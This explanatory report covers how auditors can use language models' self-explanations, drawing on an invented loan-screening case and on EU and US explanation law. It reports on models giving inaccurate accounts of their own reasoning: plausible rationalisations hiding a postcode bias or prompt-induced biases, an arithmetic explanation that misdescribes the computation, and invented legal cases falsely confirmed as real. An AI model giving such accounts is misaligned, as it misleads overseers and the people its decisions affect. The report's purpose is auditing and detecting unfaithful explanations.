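# Consistency of AI models' natural language explanations and their use in auditing

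## What model explanations are and why auditors ask for them

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Companies and public bodies use such models to sort job applications, draft medical notes and screen people who ask for credit. Anyone who can ask a model a question can also ask why it gave its answer. The reply comes within seconds, in ordinary sentences, and usually sounds reasonable. An explanation is a text in which a model states its reasons for an answer. Some researchers call it a "self-explanation" to distinguish it from the accounts that separate analysis tools compute.

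An auditor is anyone who tests a model in order to report on it, such as an employee, a regulator or an outside researcher. Auditors would like to use a model's explanations as evidence of how it makes decisions. But explanations are often inconsistent with one another, with the answers they accompany, or with the same model's decision in the next case. This inconsistency could make explanations worthless for oversight, or it could be a defect that auditors can find and developers can repair. Which view is right depends partly on how models generate explanations.

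### How a model writes an explanation

A language model produces text one word at a time. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) From the text so far the model computes a probability for every possible next word; the software draws one word according to those probabilities, appends it, and the computation starts again. Explanations come out of this loop like everything else. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, write the process as a formula. Suppose a model M has received a question q and given an answer a. The probability that it goes on to write the explanation e, made up of the words e₁ to eₙ, is, in slightly simplified notation:

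M(e | q, a) = M(e₁ | q, a) × M(e₂ | q, a, e₁) × … × M(eₙ | q, a, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word, given the question, the answer a and the earlier words of the explanation. No factor refers to the steps inside the model that led to a. The answer enters only as text, so anyone can change it. If someone replaces the model's "decline" with "approve" and asks for the reasons, the model will usually give reasons for approving.

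The formula describes a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after the answer and which therefore cannot have influenced it. In a chain of thought, the model first writes out some reasoning, drawing e from M(e | q), and then draws the answer from M(a | q, e). This reasoning can influence the answer because it is part of the text from which the model computes it, but Zhao and Daumé point out that a model's prediction may not depend on its own explanation. Many current models reason at length, answer, and then write a new explanation if someone asks for one.

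Developers can design a system so that its answer has to depend on its explanation. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, studied a system that wrote an explanation first, then used a separate network to choose the answer from the explanation alone. The system still produced explanations that contradicted each other across inputs.

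Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on explanations by language models, that a model can report very little about its own workings. The explanation comes from the same process as the prediction, they argue, but without any information about that process, which makes real introspection unlikely. This argument is a little too strong. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each new word using internal values computed for earlier words, so traces of what led to the answer can reach the explanation. But nothing in the sampling ensures that the explanation reflects those traces accurately, and a model can easily produce a fluent paragraph about debts and incomes without them.

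Asking a model to explain its predictions can also change them. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which requesting an explanation changed the predictions' accuracy. If a lender's software returns only "approve" or "decline", an auditor who also asks it for reasons is then testing a slightly different system from the one the lender uses.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and consistency

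Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, so it depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson even when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Language models' explanations tend to be plausible, partly because developers train the models to give coherent and helpful replies, and partly because the models tend to agree with the user.

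Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the answer. No one can judge it from the text alone. Zhao and Daumé point out that nobody knows beforehand how a large model combines its inputs, and that the whole computation, if written out, would be too complex for a person to follow. Auditors therefore have to infer faithfulness from indirect signs.

An explanation can be consistent with the model's other explanations, with the answer it accompanies, or with the model's other decisions, and it can pass one of these comparisons while failing another. Consistency appeals to auditors because most of these comparisons require only the model's outputs.

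An invented example helps distinguish the three properties. A bank uses a language model to screen applications for small loans. The model reads a file with the applicant's monthly income, monthly debt payments, time in the current job and postcode, and returns "approve" or "decline" with a short explanation. Ana and Ben each ask for €3,000 to buy a used car, repayable at €150 a month. Ana lives in the northern part of the city, where most people belong to an ethnic minority.

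| File | Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Time in job | Postcode | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €2,500 | €1,000 (40% of income) | 8 months | north | decline |
| Ana, postcode altered | €2,500 | €1,000 (40% of income) | 8 months | south | approve |
| Ben | €2,500 | €1,100 (44% of income) | 8 months | south | approve |

The table makes it obvious that the postcode changes the answer, but an outsider who sees only Ana's and Ben's files would have to think of altering the postcode to find this out.

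Suppose the bank asks twice why the model declined Ana. The first explanation is that her debts take up too much of her income. The second is that her debts are manageable but eight months in a job is too short. Both are plausible because a loan officer would accept either. But they are inconsistent because they disagree about her debts, and unfaithful because neither mentions the postcode.

If the model instead answered every request by saying that Ana typed her application with too many capital letters, its explanations would be perfectly consistent, but they would be false and nobody would believe them. Explanations can also be faithful without being consistent or plausible, though this case is stranger. The model's answer might depend on Ana's postcode when the request is worded one way and on a numeral in her street name when it is worded another way. Two accurate explanations would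 then contradict each other about the deciding factor, and the loan officer would find both absurd.

A bank's auditor should worry most about an explanation that is plausible but wrong and that the model gives every time, such as "her debts are too high". Herrewijnen and colleagues review studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was incorrect. Asking the same question again will not expose such an explanation, but comparing it with other evidence might, so it matters where an auditor looks for inconsistency.

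### Five places where inconsistency can appear

The easiest comparison is between explanations that a model gives to repeated or reworded requests. The software draws words at random from the model's probabilities, so identical requests can produce different explanations, and small changes of wording add more variation. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention spacing, capital letters and punctuation; removing a single comma can change a model's output. The two replies about Ana's debts, for example, form a contradictory pair, meaning two explanations by one model that cannot both be true of the same case or of the same general facts. If the second reply had mentioned only her short time in the job, the two would have differed without contradicting each other, since a bank can have more than one reason to refuse.

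A model's explanations can also contradict each other when it answers related questions about one case. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model answering two questions about the same photograph. It says there is an animal in the photograph because there is a dog, but says there is no husky because there is no dog. Similarly, the bank's model might say not to lend Ana the money because she has no room in her budget for another payment. Asked separately whether she could afford €150 a month, it might say yes because she has €1,500 left after paying her debts.

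Both of those conflicts depend on a fixed context, the photograph or the file, but others do not. Camburu and colleagues got their system to write that snowboarding is done outside for one input and that it is not for another. The loan model would contradict itself in the same way if it described eight months in a job as stable employment when explaining Ben's approval and as unstable employment when explaining Ana's refusal. An auditor can spot that conflict without looking at either file.

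A single reply can also be inconsistent if its explanation does not fit its answer. Zhao and Daumé say an explanation should count against the opposite answer as well as support the one given. In their example, GPT-4 was asked to explain why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why the same review was fake, and it pointed to the large amount of positive language both times. Each explanation reads well alone, but neither gives a reason to choose one answer over the other. The loan model would fail in this way if it declined Ana "because she has a regular salary and an existing loan", since the same explanation could be given for approving her. A more obvious failure is an explanation that argues openly for approval when the answer is "decline".

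Auditors can also compare an explanation with the model's other decisions. Suppose the model explains that it rejected Ana because debt payments above 35% of income are too high. It later approves Ben, who has the same income and time in the job but whose debt payments are 44% of his income. Ben's approval contradicts the stated rule, even if the bank never asked the model to explain it. This check only works when the explanation is specific enough to conflict with some decision. "Her overall profile is too risky" is compatible with any decision about anyone, so a model that always wrote such explanations would never fail the check.

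Finally, the answer and the explanation may depend on different parts of the input. Attribution methods quantify how much each part of an input influenced an output. An auditor can run one twice on Ana's file, once for the word "decline" and once for the sentences of the explanation. If the postcode has the most influence on the answer and the debt figures have the most influence on the explanation, the model used different evidence for the two. Some divergence is harmless, because an explanation that quotes Ana's income has to draw on the income field whatever decided the answer. A postcode that weighs heavily in the answer and hardly at all in the explanation is more suspicious. The comparison is also demanding, because attribution needs either the model's internal values or many altered copies of the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the traditional methods can scale to models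 with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### What auditors want explanations for

In Ana's case, an auditor would naturally check whether the model relied on a forbidden ground. Laws against discrimination bar lenders from deciding on ethnic origin, and a postcode can stand in for it. If the model's explanation explicitly gave Ana's postcode as the reason for declining her, the auditor would immediately have a lead that might otherwise take hundreds of paired applications to find. An explanation that left out the postcode would do little to show that the model had ignored it. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, points out that explanations also matter to applicants, because people who cannot see why a system decided against them cannot challenge a decision that is unfair, discriminatory or mistaken.

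Auditors also want to predict what a model will do with cases they have not tried. They may see a few hundred files, while the bank will process many thousands. If an explanation cites a limit of 35%, an auditor can use it to predict how the model will treat an applicant at 30% and another at 50%. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's other answers. Zhao and Daumé use it as a stand-in for faithfulness, assuming that the more accurately an explanation describes how a model decides, the more it should help an outsider predict the next decision.

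An explanation can be less reliable and still help engineers trace errors. If the explanation for a third applicant mentions a bankruptcy that appears nowhere in the file, an engineer can check whether the bank's software pasted another customer's record into the request. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who list auditing, debugging and accountability among the uses of explanations, argue that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems right for a refusal of credit, but it is too strict for debugging, where the engineer treats the explanation as a hint, checks it elsewhere, and loses a few minutes if it is wrong.

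Explanations are easier for auditors to obtain than other kinds of evidence. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, requires access to those computations and people trained to analyse them. Outside auditors often have only query access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. They can still get explanations this way, because a model gives its explanations as outputs.

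### Legal duties to explain

In the European Union, the duty to explain that matters most to a lender in December 2026 comes from data protection law. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting case, C-203/22, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The duty rests on Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, and the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says that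 neither a formula nor a full list of processing steps satisfies it. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court asked for what this report calls faithfulness, in a form the customer can understand. Its suggestion about different data is close to the second row of the table, where changing Ana's postcode turns her refusal into an approval.

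Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must also consider its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. That person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must provide them. In Ana's case, the deployer is the bank. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it.

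It is doubtful whether Ana could rely on Article 86 today. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the article's start date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe also reads the amendment as changing only the dates it specifically addresses. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers, which the law firm Cobalt says include creditworthiness assessment. The right therefore depends on a category whose rules do not yet apply. A grace period also exempts a system from the high-risk regime if a private bank puts it into service before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. On that wording, a loan model already in use could stay outside Article 86 for years.

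The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, order companies within its remit to provide access to their AI systems and explanations relating to them. The Office may appoint independent external auditors to help, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading information in reply to a request. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, its remit chiefly covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and systems in very large online platforms. A bank that builds its screener on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority.

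American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before language models existed. The rule is Regulation B, administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose the real reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of the applicant's car. Faithfulness therefore takes priority over plausibility under the rule. But the notice needs little detail, and can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

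Two further documents applied these requirements to algorithms. In one, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI not to pick inaccurate reasons from its sample checklist. The agency withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the commentary and the duty to be accurate remain.

Since 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the regulation no longer recognises liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The CFPB looks instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Because unequal outcomes are no longer enough, evidence of a lender's reasons matters more, and a model's explanations are a natural place to look for it. But they are poor evidence of anyone's intent. In the invented bank, the postcode could change thousands of answers while every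 explanation mentioned debts, even if no employee had planned it.

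## What a contradiction shows about a model

Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's model produced one explanation describing Ana's debts as too high and another describing them as manageable. The auditor knows that something is wrong but cannot yet tell whether the model's explanations misreport how it decided or accurately report a bad decision. The bank could keep using a model that decides well and explains badly, as long as nobody relied on the explanations, but it could not responsibly keep using one that assesses applicants' debts incorrectly.

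### Unfaithful or faulty

Camburu and colleagues argue that when two explanations contradict each other, either at least one of them fails to describe how the model decided, or the model decided at least one of the cases in a faulty way. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on a claim in one case and on the opposite claim in the other. The two claims cannot both be true, so the model relied on a falsehood at least once.

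In their photograph example, the model cites a dog when asked about an animal and denies there is one when asked about a husky. The contradiction could come from a fault in the model's vision or in its explanation. Suppose the picture shows a poodle. The model may have detected the dog when it processed the picture with the first question and missed it with the second. Both explanations would then accurately describe its reasoning, but its vision would be at fault, and it would have been right about the husky only by luck. Alternatively, the model may have detected a poodle both times and correctly concluded that it was not a husky. Both decisions would then be sound, but the second explanation would misstate the reason. The auditor would read the same explanations in either case. Camburu and colleagues do not try to determine which fault caused the contradictory pairs they found, and they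 note that it may vary from case to case.

Knowing how a system works can narrow down what a contradiction shows about it. One tested system chose its answer from its explanation alone. Told that a man was snowboarding in midair, it wrote that snowboarding is done outside and accepted the statement that he was outside in the snow. Given the statement "The guy is outside" instead, it wrote that snowboarding is not done outside and rejected the statement. The false sentence led to the wrong answer, so that decision was faulty, but it is still unknown why the system wrote the sentence. Turpin (2023), in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, divides the reasons for such an answer into the written reasoning and whatever made the model write it, and points out that people can see only the written reasoning.

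It also matters how the auditor collects the explanations. If the bank stores one refusal and asks the model twice to explain it, both explanations are about the same decision, so at least one must be unfaithful unless the model weighed Ana's debts in two incompatible ways at once. If the bank instead runs her application again for each explanation, there are two decisions, and the model may really have judged her debts differently in each. An auditor should therefore record which procedure the bank followed.

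### Noise and ambiguous questions

The argument still holds when chance alone produces a contradictory pair. If chance led the model to judge Ana's debts differently in two runs, one of the decisions rested on a mistaken view, and if chance affected only the explanations, at least one of them is unfaithful. But a random slip is weaker evidence about the model's general behaviour than a consistent bias in one direction. Turpin considers sampling variance a less interesting source of inconsistency and thinks other unsystematic errors may disappear as models improve.

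Chance does not seem to be the main cause of unfaithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, attributed only 5–15% of the unfaithfulness they measured to inconsistency in the model's answers. They add that a perfectly faithful model would mention its uncertainty when its answer could have gone the other way, but they never saw a model do so. If the bank's model would approve Ana in four runs out of ten, a faithful explanation of her refusal would say that the case was close.

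Explanations can also seem to contradict each other because the question is ambiguous. "Can Ana afford this loan?" might mean whether she has €150 left each month, or whether her total debts would stay within a prudent limit. A model that interprets the question differently on two occasions can give opposite answers that are both sound, each with a faithful explanation. The argument of Camburu and colleagues does not apply to these explanations, because they answer different questions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret words for probability, found this kind of shift. Asking for an explanation tended to make a model's responses vary less, but for some words they varied more. When the researchers read the individual explanations, they found incompatible interpretations of the same instruction in different trials.

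But an auditor should not excuse every conflict this way. In Turpin's experiments, when a hidden bias pushed a model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes exploited ambiguities in the question to make that answer look reasonable. The bank's model could similarly read a vague rule about "stable employment" strictly for applicants in the north and loosely for those in the south. The auditor can test for this by adding a definition to the request, for example that a job is stable after six months. If the explanations still conflict, the vague wording was not the cause.

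### How much one contradiction should count

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an auditor's belief. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the auditor is undecided between two hypotheses about the bank's model. Either its explanations are faithful, or it makes up whatever sounds good in each case. In each test, the auditor compares two explanations and records whether they contradict each other. Made-up explanations contradict each other in 30% of tests. Faithful ones also do in 5% of tests, because even a model that reports accurately will sometimes misjudge a case or misread a question.

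Starting from even odds, the probability that the model makes up its explanations after one contradiction is:

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

If ten independent tests turn up no contradiction, it is:

0.70¹⁰ / (0.70¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.599) ≈ 0.045

One contradiction raises the probability from 50% to 86%, while ten clean tests lower it from 50% to about 4.5%. A contradiction multiplies the odds by six and a clean test multiplies them by about 0.74, so it takes roughly six clean tests to cancel one contradiction.

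These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the auditor's questions are so ambiguous that faithful explanations conflict in 20% of tests, one contradiction raises the probability only to 60%. If ten rewordings of one question are so alike that the model is bound to treat them all the same way, ten clean results count as one, which lowers the probability only to 42%. Finding no contradictions is also weak evidence when the search is careless, because such a search would miss most of them under either hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues found none by hand in a system where their search program found hundreds.

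As models improve, finding no contradictions in their explanations could also become less informative. In 2023, Turpin expected better models to make fewer logical slips and contradict their own answers less often, and worried more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. If a more capable model made up its explanations but contradicted itself in only 10% of tests, it would still have about a 35% chance of showing no contradictions in ten independent tests.

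A more serious problem is that the auditor has so far considered only two hypotheses. The model might also give the same false explanation every time, for example by deciding based on postcode but always citing debts. Such explanations would conflict about as rarely as faithful ones, say in 5% of tests. If the auditor initially treats all three hypotheses as equally likely, the results are as follows.

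| Hypothesis | Contradictions per test | At the start | After one contradiction | After ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations | 5% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Explanations made up case by case | 30% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 2.3% |
| One false story told every time | 5% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 48.8% |

Ten clean tests nearly rule out made-up explanations, but the faithful model and the uniform liar remain equally likely, and even a thousand clean tests would not change that. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs a test on which they would behave differently, such as changing Ana's postcode but not her debts.

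### A stable but false explanation

Models do give false explanations that repetition would probably not expose. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one from the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was asked to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used several parallel paths, including one that roughly estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly, and combined the results to get 95. Asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

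Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such a guide. This is only one example, but people nearly always explain addition by carrying, so a model that imitates them would probably give the same explanation for almost any sum. That explanation would be consistent with the model's explanations of other sums and, as long as the model adds correctly, with all its answers. Comparing outputs could show that the explanation is false only if the model made mistakes that carrying would not produce.

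The bank's model may have learned to explain refusals in the same way. Its training text presumably contains many letters that attribute a refusal to the applicant's debts and very few that cite a postcode. Turpin adds that people often leave important causes out of their explanations and may write them to persuade. A model that imitates these explanations well will reproduce the omissions.

The evidence about Claude's arithmetic is strong but incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls these mechanistic results suggestive rather than definitive. Dalton also questions whether the addition mechanisms researchers have found so far are the full method,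 because nobody has changed a digit inside a model and had the carry change correctly with it.

Dalton's own experiments used versions of a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B. Simple classifiers, called probes, could read the carries from the model's internal values, but altering those values rarely changed the sum as it should if the model used them to carry. One technique produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never did in a further 64. So a model's internal values can contain carries even when researchers can't show that the model uses them. Claude may likewise do some carrying that Anthropic's method missed. Its explanation would then be partly true but still leave out the parallel paths.

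Claude's explanations of its own reasoning are sometimes faithful. When it calculated the square root of 0.64, researchers found the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64, inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation that they found no trace of. Someone reading only the text would have had no good reason to believe one explanation and doubt the other.

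### What consistency tests measure

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most tests of faithfulness actually measure self-consistency at the output. The tests typically alter an input or a chain of thought and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. None examines the computation that produced the answer, so a model could reach its answer by one internal route, produce its explanation by another, and still give consistent outputs. In their view, self-consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

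A faithful explanation may have to be consistent with the answer it explains, but it doesn't have to be consistent with the model's other explanations. If a model detects a dog once and misses it once, faithful reports of the two decisions will contradict each other. An auditor who discarded every contradictory explanation as unfaithful might throw away accurate evidence of a defect.

Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a policeman who questions a suspect for hours. The suspect's story may hold up only because the policeman has not yet found the question that breaks it, so a verdict of "faithful" is always provisional. A test of the model's internal workings would be more like a lie detector, which relies on signs the suspect cannot easily suppress.

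The paper also reports the results of a set of published tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. If all the tests measured faithfulness, their results should roughly agree. For LLaMA 2-7b, the share of explanations that passed on a single task ranged from 1% to 65% across the tests. Part of this spread arises because some tests examine post-hoc explanations and others chains of thought, but the chain-of-thought tests alone ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 100% on a test that suggests an answer to the model and 0% on one that cuts its reasoning short, because it was insensitive to both changes and only the first test counts that as faithful.

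This disagreement shows that the tests cannot all be good measures of faithfulness, though one of them might be. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) therefore evaluates the tests themselves. It uses pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and checks how often a test gives the faithful one the higher score. A test that usually does so is useful to an auditor even if it doesn't use the model's internals. Explanations known to be faithful are hard to find, so researchers have to construct them, and a test that works on constructed explanations may not work on ordinary ones.

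Another response is to examine the model's internal processing. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores an explanation by the share of the concepts it mentions that matter in that processing. One version of the score checks whether a concept can be detected there, and another checks whether it influences the prediction. An auditor should prefer the second version, because the probes easily detected Dalton's carries but nobody could show that the carries controlled the answer. An auditor with only query access can use neither version and has to treat every passed test as provisional.

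### Whether models can report on themselves at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the statements models produce to explain their answers are not explanations. In Sarkar's view, a model cannot report the training data, parameters or internal values that produced its earlier answer because it has no access to them. Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe.

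Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The second answer was consistent with the first, and both were false. Sarkar still sees a use for such texts, as arguments that prompt people to think critically about an output.

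Herrewijnen and colleagues adopt Sarkar's argument and add that hallucination and a tendency to please the user can produce coherent but misleading reasons. They also doubt that existing tests can settle whether an explanation is misleading. Many tests delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the prediction changes. But a model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training. They accept that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words, but they object to treating a single run, or one slightly altered input, as conclusive.

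Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong, because a transformer's internal values can carry traces of the decision into the explanation. There is also experimental evidence that models can report something about how they decide. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews a study in which researchers fine-tuned two models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, such as a large weight for price and a small one for size. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices, at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights.

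However, the models might have been retrieving a fact about their preferences that fine-tuning had stored, rather than observing their own decisions. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with a less favourable result. Models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The overview concludes that the evidence for privileged access, meaning access to internal states that an outside observer lacks, is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a model's decision and its report share the same internal structure. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether models can be taught to describe their internal mechanisms accurately.

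An explanation based on a stored fact is as useful to an auditor as one based on introspection, provided the fact is true. But stored facts can go out of date. If the bank changed its instructions to the model, the model's account of how it weighs debts might stay the same. Also, even correlations of 0.5 mean that the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real weights, and this was in an experiment designed to give the models something to report.

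Turpin found serious faults in models' explanations but still defends asking for them. In the experiments, biases such as always placing the correct answer first in the examples cut accuracy by as much as 36% on average across 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the biased answers. Turpin adapts an old joke about statistics, that it is easy to lie with them but "easier to lie without them". A model can give detailed reasons that hide the real ones, but misconduct would be easier if it never had to give any.

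That seems right where someone checks the reasons. Each time the bank's model cites high debts, the auditor can compare that claim with Ben's file and with every other approval. If the model actually relies on the postcode, its explanations have to fit thousands of decisions that followed a different rule. The advantage disappears if the auditor accepts a reason as vague as "overall profile", or if nobody makes the comparison. Sarkar warns that explaining a false statement can make it more convincing, so unchecked reasons could leave the bank worse off than no reasons.

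### Inconsistent explanations and wrong answers

Inconsistent explanations are only weakly linked to wrong answers, so an auditor who doesn't know the right answers can't rely on inconsistency to find errors. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured consistency by whether a model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation. For LLaMA-2 13B, the correlation between this measure and correct answers averaged 0.099 over seven datasets, and ranged from −0.048 to 0.219. The average rose to 0.185 after they trained the model to be more consistent.

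Chen and colleagues conclude that inconsistent explanations suggest wrong predictions. That is true on average, but a correlation of 0.099 accounts for about 1% of the variation in correctness, and even 0.185 accounts for less than 4%. An auditor who checked the least consistent cases first would find errors only slightly faster than one who picked cases at random.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, found almost no relation between consistency and accuracy, which they call "largely orthogonal". They defined consistency as how far an answer and its explanation rely on the same words of the input, and tested two Llama models on four datasets. The average rank correlation between answer and explanation was about 0.11 to 0.22 with one attribution method and about 0.39 to 0.46 with another. With the first method, the scores for right and wrong answers differed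 by at most 0.011, and wrong answers sometimes scored higher.

Both studies used fairly small models that are now old, and neither counted contradictory pairs, so the link may be stronger elsewhere. But there are good reasons to expect it to be weak, since a model can apply a false belief consistently, and it can also contradict itself while giving correct answers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then answers that penguins cannot. Both answers are correct, but the explanation is false. If the bank's auditor found the same kind of contradiction in Ana's file, correcting the explanation would not change her refusal, and the auditor would still have to check whether the refusal was justified.

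## Eliciting explanations that can be compared

A bank normally keeps one explanation for each decision, so an auditor who wants to compare explanations has to get the model to write more of them. The table lists six ways to do this, from least to most demanding.

| Method | What the auditor changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing | Explanations that vary by chance |
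| Rewording | The wording of the request, but not its meaning | Explanations that depend on phrasing |
| Two formats | The form in which the model gives its reasons | A ranking of reasons that conflicts with the model's advice on what to change |
| Related questions | The question, but not the file | Conflicting claims about one case |
| Reversed questions | The order of the two things compared | A bias towards one answer, with arguments that shift to support it |
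| Adversarial search | Whatever might trigger a contradiction | Rare contradictions about a case or about general facts |

Repeated sampling may take only ten extra requests per file, while an adversarial search can involve millions of candidate statements and require training a second model.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to send the same request several times. How much the replies vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the replies should be identical, but in practice they still vary. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy differed by up to 15% across identical runs, even with the models set to be as deterministic as possible.

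An auditor has to separate changes in the explanation from changes in the answer. If the bank's model declines Ana in seven runs and approves her in three, its explanations will differ between the two groups. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares only the reasoning that led to the most common answer. In Ana's case, the auditor would set aside the three approvals and compare the reasons for the seven refusals. Those reasons can contradict each other even when the model gives the same answer almost every time. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) also scores the stability of answers and of reasoning separately, using three runs for each question, and cites earlier evidence that the two do not go together.

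Shergadwala, who works at the software company Workday, simulated two tools for personnel departments, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Language models acting as judges then checked whether the tools had followed their instructions. The judge models answered each question with yes or no and a short justification, and repeated the check many times. Their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

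The justifications agreed much less. To compare them, a program extracted each one's central point, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped the points that were nearly identical. The score was the share of runs that fell in the largest group. It was above 90% for instructions about specific items in the text, between 35% and 83% for instructions about tone and style, and as low as about 19% for word counts. A judge model could therefore confirm in every run that a text was within its 200-word limit but give a different count in most runs.

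The different word counts contradict each other, because a text cannot have both 155 and 156 words. The scores for tone and style are harder to interpret, because a justification that mentions a review's warm opening and one that mentions its encouraging close would fall into different groups, though both could be true. The bank's auditor would get clearer results by asking for figures, such as the share of Ana's income that goes to debt payments, than by asking for her general strengths and weaknesses.

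The format of the request can affect how consistent a model's explanations are more than the choice of model does. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two tasks, recommending a financial adviser to a client and rating how risky a user's request was. In both, the model also ranked the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers then sent the same input again and counted how many of the three positions had changed.

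| Task | Model names the factors in its own words | Model picks from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an adviser | 93% of positions changed | 24% changed |
| Rating a request's risk | 86% changed | 24% changed |

Much of the difference comes from the counting method. If a model writes "high debts" once and "large existing loans" the next time, it has given the same reason in different words. A fixed list removes this problem, so the remaining 24% is a better measure of real change. Even that figure includes harmless reordering, since two of the three positions change when the model swaps its second and third factors.

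The bank's auditor could ask the model to choose its reasons from a list of income, debts, time in the job and postcode. The answers would be easy to compare, but the model could no longer give a reason the auditor had not thought of, such as the number in Ana's street name. It seems sensible to collect some free-form explanations first and then build the list from them.

### Rewording the request

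People ask for the same thing in different ways, so an auditor should check whether the bank's model gives the same reasons to someone who writes "Why was I turned down?" as to someone who writes "Please state the grounds for refusal". It is hard to make sure that the rewordings mean the same thing. For example, "Could Ana have been approved?" looks similar but calls for a different answer.

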